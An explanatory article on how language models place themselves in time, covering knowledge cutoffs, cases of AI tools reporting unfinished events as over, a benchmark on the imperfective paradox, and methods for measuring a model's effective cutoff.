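# How language models should place themselves in time when events are still unresolved

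## What does a model need to know to place itself in time?

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from a huge collection of writing that ends at some date. People then use the model for months or years and ask it about elections, laws and wars that have changed since that date. To answer well, the model has to distinguish between events that had finished by then, events that have finished since, and events whose outcome nobody knows yet. Models make two opposite mistakes when they report undecided events as settled and when they deny or doubt events that have happened.

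### From training text to daily use

In pre-training, the first stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. With text, the model's task is to predict each word from the words before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly changes the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that set the strengths of its internal connections. The model keeps only these weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that a model does not store text like a database and cannot go back to its training documents afterwards.

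Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training text. The period the model knows well often ends earlier, partly because even a recent copy of the web includes outdated pages (Ai2, 2025).

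Public models are released some months after their training cutoff, so their weights alone are never up to date, even on launch day. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. The model's newest text was therefore more than four months old at release, and will be more than sixteen months old by the time Anthropic retires the model. The gap before release was shorter for its successor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release on 1 September.

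A model usually receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or the product's operator, before the user's question. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses this prompt in its own apps to supply the current date at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to the API, through which other firms build products on Anthropic's models, so the same model may be given the date in one product but not in another.

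### Why the weights hold no clock

A language model's answer can depend on the current date only if the text it receives contains the date or some clue to it. The model's weights are the same on the day of release and a year later, so the same input gives the same probabilities for every possible answer on both days. Slashdot's *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?* summarises an interview in which Yervant Kulbashian, an expert in AI and robotics, compared a language model to a castaway on an island stocked with books but no watch.

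Training text gives a model only limited help in placing itself in time, because each document has its own present. In a newspaper report of 3 March 2009, "today" is 3 March 2009. In a blog post from 2017, "this year" is 2017. A preview of a cup final describes the match as upcoming, while another page in the same collection describes it as over. A reader who knows the current date can easily place these pages in time, but pre-training combines them, and across the combined text "today" means thousands of different days.

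The LessWrong post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes language models failing to place an ordinary question in time. A person takes "in December" to mean last December, but several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, did not tie the month to any particular year. When asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, one model reasoned about whether the species "generally overlapped with December". These examples are revealing but anecdotal, because the author ran few systematic tests.

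A model's weights contain some information about when its training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the opening "In [year] there" and looked for the year at which the most likely next verb changes from past to present or future. On average, that year was about ten months from the end of the pre-training data. This helps estimate when a model's training data ends, but not how much time has passed since then.

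### Three dates

Three dates are enough to describe the problem. C is the model's knowledge cutoff. N is the present date, when someone is using the model. R is the date when an event's outcome becomes final.

If R falls before C, the outcome is settled and may be in the model's training data, though coverage of the last months before a cutoff can be thin. If R falls between C and N, the outcome is settled and publicly known, but the model won't have it unless it can search or somebody provides it. If R falls after N, the outcome is still undecided, so a search can't find it.

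The developer sets the training cutoff, and the training text often gives an expected resolution date for scheduled events such as elections and rocket launches. The current date has to come from outside the model. With all three dates, a model can infer that something has been decided without having the outcome, which is useful to tell a user. It can't do this without the current date, because an election held last month and one due next month look the same from the weights. In both cases, the last training text about the election describes a vote still to come. Wars and resignations are harder because they have no timetable. Even when the model has the current date, it can only say how things stood at its training cutoff and that they may have changed.

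Many events also last for weeks or years. If an event was under way at C, the training text covers only part of it. The text may include an election's polls but not its count, or only the first half of a trial. If an event is under way at N, nobody yet knows how the rest of it will turn out, and a good answer distinguishes what has already happened from what is still undecided.

### One election from several dates

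Portugal's 2026 presidential election had two rounds. No candidate won a majority in the 18 January round; António José Seguro came first with 31% and André Ventura second with 23.5%. Seguro won the run-off on 8 February with about 67% and took office on 9 March. R is therefore 8 February 2026 for the question of who won.

Real models have training cutoffs both before and after that date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of Claude Opus 4.5's training data in August 2025. Fable 5's text ends in January 2026, which falls between the two rounds if it runs to the end of the month. Fable 5.1's text ends in June 2026. In the table, each model is asked "Who won Portugal's 2026 presidential election?" on a particular day. It is told the date but has no search tool.

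| Model and cutoff (C) | Present date (N) | State of the event | A truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, August 2025 | 10 December 2025 | Open for everyone | "Nobody yet. The vote is due early next year." |
| Opus 4.5, August 2025 | 25 January 2026 | Under way at N | "The first round was due this month. I don't know how it went, or whether there will be a run-off." |
| Opus 4.5, August 2025 | 1 May 2026 | Settled between C and N | "The election should be over by now, but I don't know the result. A search would show it." |
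| Fable 5, January 2026 | 1 August 2026 | Under way at C, settled by N | "Seguro and Ventura went through to a run-off on 8 February. That date has passed, and I don't know who won." |
| Fable 5.1, June 2026 | 5 December 2026 | Settled before C | "António José Seguro, with about two thirds of the vote in the run-off." |

A model can know the date and the calendar and still be unable to tell whether an event is over, as in the second row. R itself was uncertain in advance, because a majority on 18 January would have ended the contest that day. Before 2026, only one direct presidential election in Portugal, that of 1986, had gone to a second round, so a model reasoning from precedent on 25 January would have wrongly concluded that the country had a president-elect.

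R also depends on the question. The winner of Portugal's presidential election was clear on 8 February, but the office didn't change hands until 9 March, so the sentence "Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa is president of Portugal" remained true until then.

No row has the election under way at both C and N, because the two rounds were only three weeks apart and models take longer than that to release. But a war or a long trial can easily span both dates. In those cases, a truthful answer gives the last known state with its date and leaves open what has happened since.

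### Three errors

Premature closure is the error of reporting a pending event as decided or finished. R lies after N, but the model answers as if R came before N. Newsio's *ChatGPT tells users Labour has already won the election* (2024) recounts that in early June 2024 OpenAI's chatbot told users Labour had won the British general election due on 4 July. Labour did go on to win, but the answer was still an error when ChatGPT gave it, because there was no result yet. Fable 5 would be guessing in much the same way if it named Seguro in August 2026 on the strength of his first-round lead, since it would have the right name but no evidence of the final result.

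Post-cutoff disbelief is the error of denying the present date or a real event that falls between C and N, or treating either as fiction. In July 2024, hours after the shooting at Donald Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, ChatGPT called rumours of an assassination attempt misinformation, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models tell genuine citations from invented ones. Several models wrongly flagged genuine papers more often when the papers were newer than their training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reached a false-alarm rate of 59.5%. A higher-tier Google model with a comparable cutoff did better, which *HALLMARK* attributes to post-training. An early cutoff therefore doesn't always lead a model to disbelieve newer information, and much depends on what the model has learned to do when it doesn't recognise something.

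An outdated answer is a statement that was true at C and no longer is, but is presented to the user as current. Fable 5 would give one if it named Rebelo de Sousa as president in August 2026. The error is easy to miss when the outdated fact is only a step in the model's reasoning. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMLagBench* that models may blend outdated information with general knowledge while they reason, so that the user sees the conclusion but not the outdated fact behind it.

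### Why one cure can worsen another error

Outdated answers and disbelief both come from treating the present as if it were still C. Having the model assume that a good deal of time has passed addresses both, but it can lead the model to report unresolved events as finished. If Opus 4.5 assumed that a year had passed since August 2025, the assumption would work well in the summer of 2026, but on 10 December 2025 it would lead the model to report the Portuguese election as over, five weeks before the first vote. Telling the model to treat nothing after C as having happened prevents that mistake but brings back the outdated answers and disbelief.

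To fix the Labour error, OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for the results of elections that had not concluded and send people to sources such as the Electoral Commission. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers* describes a stock reply that the chatbot had no information. Newsio quotes a more helpful reply that the election had not yet taken place, which was correct in June but false by the middle of July. The rule works only if the system has current information about which elections have concluded. A model relying on its weights alone would withhold the result of every election since its cutoff.

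A system prompt can also correct a model's disbelief in a real event. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these prompts, reports that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison writes that without the line the model would deny this, because of its cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. If he is right, learning to reject a false claim of victory led the model to reject a true one as well. This is his explanation, not an experimental result. Anthropic lists the training data for the 4.6 models as running to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so the model could make this error even about an event resolved before its stated cutoff.

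A patch of this kind covers only one event and can go out of date. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026, contains a notice about an event from the following month. According to the notice, as quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm this if asked. A notice written in July can be outdated by October, and Anthropic added a warning that things may have changed since, with an instruction to check for newer information where search is available.

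A more general approach is to give the model both dates without pushing it in either direction. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the model answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date, which software fills in. When asked about things like current officeholders, the model should give its latest information and note that this may be out of date. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check. This guards against all three errors, but it also means that a model without search won't confirm a real event of October 2026 when a user correctly mentions it.

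## Why do models report planned or ongoing events as finished?

A model can announce a result too early even when its source text is only hours old. On 3 January 2025, some BBC News app users received an iPhone notification that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, was not due to play the final until that evening. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, Apple's AI software had written the notification from a BBC story about his semi-final win the night before. The software correctly summarised the other two stories in the same notification.

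Littler did win the final, by seven sets to three according to RNZ's *Luke 'The Nuke' Littler downs Van Gerwen 7-3 to become youngest champ* (2025). The Irish Examiner's *Apple says it will update AI feature after inaccurate news alerts* reports that Apple promised an update to make it clearer which notifications were AI summaries. Such a label warns readers but doesn't prevent the error.

The error in this case most likely arose when the software shortened the story. Dropping "semi-final" from a phrase such as "won his World Championship semi-final" is enough to make it false. An old knowledge cutoff can't explain the error, because the software had the relevant story as input.

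A similar error reached users of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 5 July 2026. An AI-written news feature in its prediction market app reported that Norway had beaten Brazil 3–2 in a football World Cup match that hadn't started. PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn't Started* (2026) reports that Coinbase's own market page showed a weather delay at the time, so the company already had the information needed to catch the mistake. The OECD's *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* (2026) classes the alert as an incident, partly because it could have influenced people's trades.

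Norway then won 2–1, with both goals from Erling Haaland. According to PYMNTS, the system named the right winner and scorer but invented the score. FIFA's *Post Match Summary Report* (2026) records that Norway beat Senegal 3–2 on 22 June, and AP (2026) reports that Haaland scored twice in that game too. The system may have drawn on coverage of that match and attached its score to the new opponent, but this is a guess based on the matching numbers. Coinbase's head of consumer products, Max Branzburg, wrote that the company had fixed the error, but he gave no cause in the statement PYMNTS quotes.

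Chatbots made the same mistake about the Super Bowl of February 2024. A user asked one for the betting odds, and it replied that "the Super Bowl already happened!" The answer gave the current date as 11 February, placed the game on 10 February, and had the San Francisco 49ers beating the Kansas City Chiefs 34–28. The game took place on 11 February and the Chiefs won. NESN (2024) attributes the answer to ChatGPT, while Hypertext attributes it to Google's Gemini and adds that Microsoft's Copilot also described a 49ers victory, including a rally led by their quarterback. Betting odds only make sense before a game, so the wording of the question didn't push the chatbot towards a finished event.

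### How verbs place an event in time

The Coinbase alert's error was to state an expectation, or a stray result, in the past tense. Expecting Norway to win was not itself an error. Opta, a sports data company, also published figures on unplayed World Cup matches that week, but it gave them as probabilities. PYMNTS reports that on 9 July, Opta's simulations gave Norway a 6.6% chance of winning the title.

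Tense locates an event relative to the present. Aspect, a separate part of grammar, describes how the event unfolds, such as whether it is complete or ongoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* gives "He is building a house" as an example of the English form for ongoing processes.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1947 that every tense relates three points in time: speech time, when somebody speaks or writes the sentence; event time, when the event happens; and reference time, the time the sentence is about. In "Littler won", the event time and reference time coincide, and both come before the speech time. In "By ten o'clock Littler had won", the win came before the reference time, ten o'clock, which is also before the speech time. "Littler has won" also describes an earlier win, but its reference time is the present, which is why people use it for fresh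 news.

The speaker and listener in a conversation share a speech time, but a written text keeps its author's speech time, so each document in a model's training text has its own present. If a newspaper prints "The final is on Sunday" on a Thursday, the match is still to come for someone reading on Saturday and over for someone reading on Monday.

The verb in that example doesn't show whether the event has happened, because English uses the present tense for scheduled events and, in headlines, for things that have just happened. Both uses appeared in Apple's notifications on 3 January 2025. One included "South Korean investigators call off arrest attempt", which had already happened. The other, sent to users of the BBC Sport app, included "Luke Littler faces Michael van Gerwen in PDC World Championship final", which had not happened yet. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know something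 about arrests, darts tournaments and the date. The second notification described the darts final correctly, but the same software also got it wrong that day.

Text written before an event can also mislead a model. A preview of a final usually contains almost everything a match report does, including the teams, the venue, the star players and often a predicted score. For earlier finals, the training text also includes reports of who won, so the model learns to follow "The final was won by" with a name. For a final after the knowledge cutoff, the training text has only previews, but a name is still the most likely next word, and the previews contain many names. How likely a model is to use the past tense by mistake here may also depend on its tense-implied year, the year at which its verbs switch from past to present.

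### "Was building" and "built"

Events under way raise a different difficulty. If athletes were running on a track, then they ran on the track, even if hail drove them off after a minute. But a carpenter who was building a gazebo may not have built one. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox, after "imperfective", their term for verb forms that present an event as unfinished.

The difference depends on whether the action has a built-in end point. Any stretch of running is itself running, so "they ran" is true after one minute, but "they built a gazebo" is not true until the gazebo is finished. Linguists call actions with an end point telic and those without one atelic. The end point often comes from the whole phrase rather than the verb alone. If two governments were negotiating, they negotiated, but if they were negotiating a ceasefire, they may not have negotiated one.

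This is a paradox because explaining "was building a gazebo" requires mentioning a finished gazebo, yet the sentence can be true even if the gazebo is never finished. In the 1970s the linguist David Dowty proposed a solution using possible worlds. On his account, the sentence is true if the carpenter finishes the gazebo in every "inertia world", meaning every version of events in which things continue from that moment without interruption. The real world may not be an inertia world, because storms, illness or unpaid bills can interrupt the work. The sentence therefore describes what the work was leading to, without implying that the gazebo was finished.

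Most pending events that people ask about are heading towards an outcome, as a trial heads towards a verdict, a vote count towards a winner, and a merger review towards a decision. A model that treats the real world as an inertia world, where events run their normal course without interruption, will report all of them as complete.

### Four hundred test items

In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) tested whether models apply this distinction. They chose 100 telic verbs, such as "build" and "bake", and 100 atelic ones, such as "run" and "swim". For each verb, they prepared one short premise that left the action under way and one that interrupted it, which gave four groups of 100 items. They used Gemini to help write the sentences, and three native English speakers rated and corrected them.

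Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis in the simple past, and the model has to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". Given only that the carpenter was building a gazebo, the correct answer to "The carpenter built a gazebo" is "Unknown". If the premise adds that a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on, the correct answer is "False". For the running athletes, the correct answer is "True" whether or not the premise includes hail.

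In ordinary conversation, a listener might reasonably assume that the gazebo was finished, but the basic prompt instructed the model to act as a strict logician, use only the text provided and make no common-sense assumptions.

Ma and Miyao measure the error with what they call the teleological bias rate, from the Greek word for a goal. For a group G of items with telic verbs, it is

TBR(G) = (number of items in G answered "True") ÷ (number of items in G).

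With 100 items in each group, a rate of 0.98 means that the model classified 98 of the 100 actions as complete. A model could get a low rate by never answering "True", so a second measure subtracts the bias rate for uninterrupted telic actions from the model's accuracy on uninterrupted atelic ones. A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that always answers "True" would score 1 − 1 = 0.

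All seven models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up their weights. The table shows their results with the basic prompt.

| Model | Unfinished telic actions judged complete | Interrupted telic actions judged complete | Uninterrupted atelic actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 51% | 98% |
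| Mistral 7B | 97% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 55% | 97% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 98% | 57% | 100% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 50% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 97% | 75% | 100% |

Six of the seven models judged nearly every unfinished action to be complete. Qwen2.5 did so about half the time, which gave it a score of 0.44 on the second measure, while none of the others scored above 0.06.

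The middle column is more surprising. Its premises describe what went wrong, yet models still judged between 46% and 75% of the interrupted actions complete. Ma and Miyao conclude that the expectation of success can override what the text states. That is true of many items, but the interruption cut the rate of such judgments by roughly half in five of the seven models. It had a smaller effect on GLM-4 and none on Qwen2.5.

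Accuracy on the interrupted items was lower still, between 3% and 47%, but the scoring is a little harsh. Ma and Miyao count "Unknown" as wrong, though a strict logician could defend it, because a carpenter who loses a frame to a storm might start again. The bias rate is fairer because it counts only answers of "True", which nothing in the premise supports.

### What prompting and size changed

Ma and Miyao then tried three more elaborate prompts. One gave the linguistic rule that "was building" doesn't imply completion, while "was running" does imply that running took place. Another had the model reason step by step about whether the action had an end point and whether anyone completed it. The last had the model first list three ways the action could occur without the result.

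The first figure in each table cell is the share of unfinished telic actions that the model judged complete, so lower is better. The second is the share of uninterrupted atelic actions that it judged correctly, so higher is better.

| Model | Basic prompt | Rule supplied | Step by step | Listing interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% / 98% | 45% / 99% | 33% / 65% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% / 97% | 9% / 72% | 3% / 37% | 0% / 2% |
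| Gemma 2 9B | 94% / 100% | 40% / 88% | 2% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 94% | 100% / 98% |

Listing interruptions eliminated the original error in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, but those models then rejected the inference that athletes who were running had run. Ma and Miyao call this a calibration crisis, in which models swing from assuming that everything gets finished to treating nothing as certain.

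The prompt itself causes part of the collapse. For the running athletes, it requires three situations in which they were running but did not run. No such situation exists, so a model that follows the instruction has to invent them, and then has three reasons to reject a valid inference. The step-by-step prompt has a similar but weaker effect because it has the model check whether someone completed an action that has no defined endpoint.

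Supplying the rule did much less damage. It more than halved Llama's error without worsening its judgements about running and swimming, but it didn't change DeepSeek LLM's error and only reduced Mistral's from 97% to 94%. So, at least in some models, a prompt can reduce premature closure without making the model overcautious about everything, if it explains when to infer completion rather than just encouraging suspicion.

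Ma and Miyao ran the basic prompt on five sizes of Qwen2.5, and the larger models generally did better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged every unfinished action complete. The share judged complete was 53% at 7 billion parameters, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The paper describes the trend as monotonic, meaning that each increase in size brings an improvement, but the results got slightly worse at two of the four increases. Most of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion. The 72-billion model still answered only 43% of the interrupted items correctly, and all five results come from one family of models.

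### Do models expect goals to succeed?

Ma and Miyao attribute the errors to a reporting bias in the training text. People tend to mention a goal when it matters to how the story turns out, and the story often implies that the goal was achieved. A model trained on such text would learn that someone building a gazebo will soon finish it. This is plausible, but Ma and Miyao don't measure how often the goals in any training collection succeed.

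The results with the basic prompt also fit a simpler explanation, which the paper raises. A model might treat "was doing" as equivalent to "did" for every verb, because the two sentences share most of their words. It would then be right about running and wrong about building, even without assuming that carpenters usually finish what they build. The scores of six of the seven models match this pattern almost exactly. However, a model that only matched words would ignore the storm, which made a large difference for most models.

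One way to separate the explanations is to check whether the error varies with the kind of goal. Ma and Miyao sorted their telic verbs into four classes. On interrupted items, the models averaged 46% accuracy for verbs of movement towards a destination, such as "cross", and only 18% for verbs of creation, such as "build". Ma and Miyao suggest that the idea of a new object coming into existence influences the models especially strongly. But there were only eight movement verbs, against 39 creation verbs, so a single item changes a model's movement score by more than twelve points. On items without an interruption, the gap between the two classes shrank to about seven points.

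A better test would use goals that usually fail. Many of the verbs in the test describe household or office jobs, such as baking, ironing and printing, which people normally finish. If models treat events as finished because such events usually are, they should do so less often for someone who was writing a novel or negotiating a peace treaty. If they are matching words, the type of goal should make no difference. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that building a house is more easily interrupted than drawing a circle, and that their design doesn't separate these two kinds of event.

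The paper also argues that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" internally, and lose it only when they draw a conclusion. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from BERT, a small 2018 Google model that was not one of the seven. Ma and Miyao measured the similarity between the lists of numbers that BERT produces for the two verb forms. If confusing the forms caused the errors, verbs with more similar forms should have led to more of them. But the forms of movement verbs were slightly more alike than those of creation verbs, with medians of about 0.78 and 0.75, and the seven models handled movement verbs better.

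That correlation is based on four verb classes and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). More importantly, BERT's representations don't show what Llama or Gemma represents. Researchers could make the same measurement inside the seven models, since their weights are public. Until someone does, it is unknown whether these models fail to represent the distinction or represent it but don't use it.

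It is also unclear how people would score on the inference questions, because the three native speakers rated the sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity but did not answer those questions. Some of the labels are debatable too. The telic list includes "sweep", "mop" and "polish", but many English speakers would accept that someone who was sweeping the floor swept it.

*CoRE* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2025) tested some larger models on a related task. The models judged whether a description such as "Sam was sleeping well" means the same as "Sam slept well", answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", first without the story about Sam and then with it. The paper scored each answer with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases where that answer is correct and seldom gives it when it is wrong.

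With the story, OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 0.37 to 0.69 on the positive cases and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the negative ones. On the "Unsure" cases its score fell from 0.15 to 0.11, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored zero with or without the story. These models could use context to choose between yes and no, but they rarely identified the cases where the answer couldn't be known. The comparison with the gazebo is loose, because sleeping has no built-in end point and "was sleeping" therefore implies "slept".

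Every model in the two experiments dates from 2024 or earlier. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that the frontier models of late 2026 would handle the gazebo sentences much better, though this extrapolates from one model family. The Coinbase alert shows that at least one commercial product was still making similar errors in July 2026, but PYMNTS doesn't identify the model behind it, which could be a small, cheap one that makes mistakes the best models no longer make. The experiments also don't show whether further training would remove the bias, since Ma and Miyao tried only prompts.

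### When a page's date replaces the event's date

None of the example sentences in Ma and Miyao's test contains a date, so confusion about dates can't explain their results, but it may well explain other cases of premature closure. A news page usually gives its full publication date at the top and the event date further down, often as "tonight", "on Sunday" or "later this year". A model that learns from the page, or finds it in a search, can easily mistake the publication date for the event date.

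A model may mistake the date of a text for the date of the event it describes. If the text was written after the event, the model places the event too late. For example, a 2024 page about a trial that ended in 2019 might lead it to date the verdict to 2024. Previews and announcements cause the opposite error, and the model treats a plan as something that has already happened. Suppose a company announces in June that a phone will go on sale in September, and every article about the phone in the model's training text dates from June. If someone asks in July whether the phone is out, the model might say it came out last month.

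Laws and court cases are more open to this confusion because they pass through several dated stages. A law may pass in one year and take effect in the next. A court may hear an appeal in March and rule on it in October. Each stage produces a burst of articles, and a model that connects the case with the date of the first burst may mistake the hearing for the ruling.

The Super Bowl answer fits this pattern. It placed the game one day early, on 10 February, when the sports pages would have carried previews and predicted scores. A preview from that day could account for the wrong date, and a prediction for the 34–28 score. The Coinbase alert might have a similar origin, if an article published on the day of the Brazil match mentioned Norway's earlier 3–2 win and the system mistook that score for that day's news. Both reconstructions are guesses. Researchers could test them by giving a model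 the same preview under several publication dates and checking whether its account of the event changes with the date.

The Littler notification fits this explanation less well. The story appeared less than a day after the semi-final, and misdating the win from Thursday to Friday wouldn't explain mistaking a semi-final for the final. The software seems to have mistaken one stage of the tournament for the whole tournament, as a model might mistake the first round of Portugal's election for the whole election.

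Whether telling a model the present date will help depends on which of these causes is at work. It doesn't help with the gazebo, because the date doesn't show whether the carpenter finished. It helps with a scheduled event only if the model also has the right date for the event. If a model mistakes the 10 February date at the top of a preview for the date of the Super Bowl, and is told that today is 11 February, it will conclude that the game is over because 10 February has passed.

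## How far does a model's knowledge reach, and does the model know?

Developers use the term "knowledge cutoff" for different dates, such as the end of the training data or an earlier date up to which they consider the model's knowledge reliable. Either may differ from the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge of a particular subject is good.

### The dates developers publish

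Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a specification page, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 for a model released that October. Anthropic defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The page's comparison table uses February while Anthropic's help page uses July, so someone looking up the model could easily take either date as its cutoff.

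The gap probably comes from the mix of data. InfoQ (2025) reports that the public web text in Haiku 4.5's training data ran through February 2025. The rest included material from paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated. If the training data from after February through July came only from these other sources, it would have included little about that spring's news.

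Newer Claude models don't show this gap. Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in its latest line-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only one date, a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026.

Even when two cutoff dates match, some training data may have been collected after them. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company collected some of Opus 5's training data as late as July 2026, two months after the stated cutoff. The model may still not know what happened in June, because a web page collected in July may be ten years old. Opus 5's system prompt also describes Anthropic's June suspension of two models, which suggests that Anthropic didn't expect the model to know about the suspension.

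### Finding the version a model expects

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defined the effective cutoff and proposed measuring it by comparing dated versions of the same page to find the one the model predicts best.

The measure of predictability is perplexity, which depends on the probability the model gave to each token, a word or part of a word, before reading it. If a text has n tokens and the model gives the i-th one probability pᵢ, then

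perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n).

A model that gave each token in a text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10 on that text. A lower perplexity means the model gave the tokens higher probabilities on average.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of each copy through a model to get a score. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For example, if a model learned about Liverpool mostly from 2019 copies of the city's page, the 2019 wording should score lower than the 2023 wording.

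Three older open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. Later models lagged years behind their data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's web data ran to February 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around January 2020.

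The training data for several of these models are public, so the team could look for the cause. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says they tried the same methods on some closed models but could not verify those findings.

The results for news were different. When Cheng and colleagues tested the older models on New York Times articles, perplexity began to rise for articles from early 2020, when the models' web data ended. Newspapers rarely rewrite an article every month, so the latest version has few older ones to compete with, compared with dozens for an encyclopedia page.

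Perplexity shows which wording is most probable under a model, which is not quite the same as the answer it would give. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It is also a poor guide to when the training data end. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that its estimates were off by 2.71 years on average across 13 models, much more than their own estimates from verb tense. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data end in December 2023, perplexity gave May 2019. Much of this "error" is the gap that Cheng and colleagues set out to expose, because they were measuring how current a model's Wikipedia knowledge is, not when data collection stopped.

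### Quizzing models on the news

LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues published in November 2025, needs only a model's answers. It has 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. One is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. The team used a language model to help draw questions from news stories, then checked them by hand and removed those a model could answer without having seen the news, such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

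Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then looks for change points, the dates at which the tested model's average score shifts. It divides the timeline into stretches, each with its own average. More divisions always fit the scores better, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than the penalty.

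The table compares the results with the date each developer gives and the date the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Change points | Refusals after the last change point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
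| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has two partial cutoffs. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may first have trained the model on data ending in early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer text.

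There is reason to doubt this explanation. At least 13 of the 35 models tested, from nine developers, have a change point in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may get harder around that point, or the models may share a source of web text that contains less material from then on. The later change points vary much more between models and often fall close to the developer's date, so they are better evidence about individual models.

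The scores also combine what a model knows with how willing it is to answer. Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a refusal scores 0, which the scale implies, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it answered in each period, so nearly all of the drop came from answering fewer questions. Sonnet 4 may have known less about 2023 and 2024 and recognised the gaps, or it may have been more cautious about recent events.

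GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, still attempted two thirds of the questions about the period after September 2023, even though its average on those it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28 by the same calculation. Someone asking it about early 2024, which is before OpenAI's stated cutoff, would often have received a wrong answer instead of "I don't know."

### Why knowledge is older than the cutoff

One cause is that web crawls contain old copies of pages. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Cheng and colleagues found that a 2023 release contained versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but two versions of a page that differ in a few sentences, or even just in spacing, can both remain. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but its text still got in through copies on other sites.

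Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on, deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies of Wikipedia text from the web then made up a larger share of the training data. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl as a source. But filtering of such data may have improved since 2024, and no comparable measurements are public for the newest closed models.

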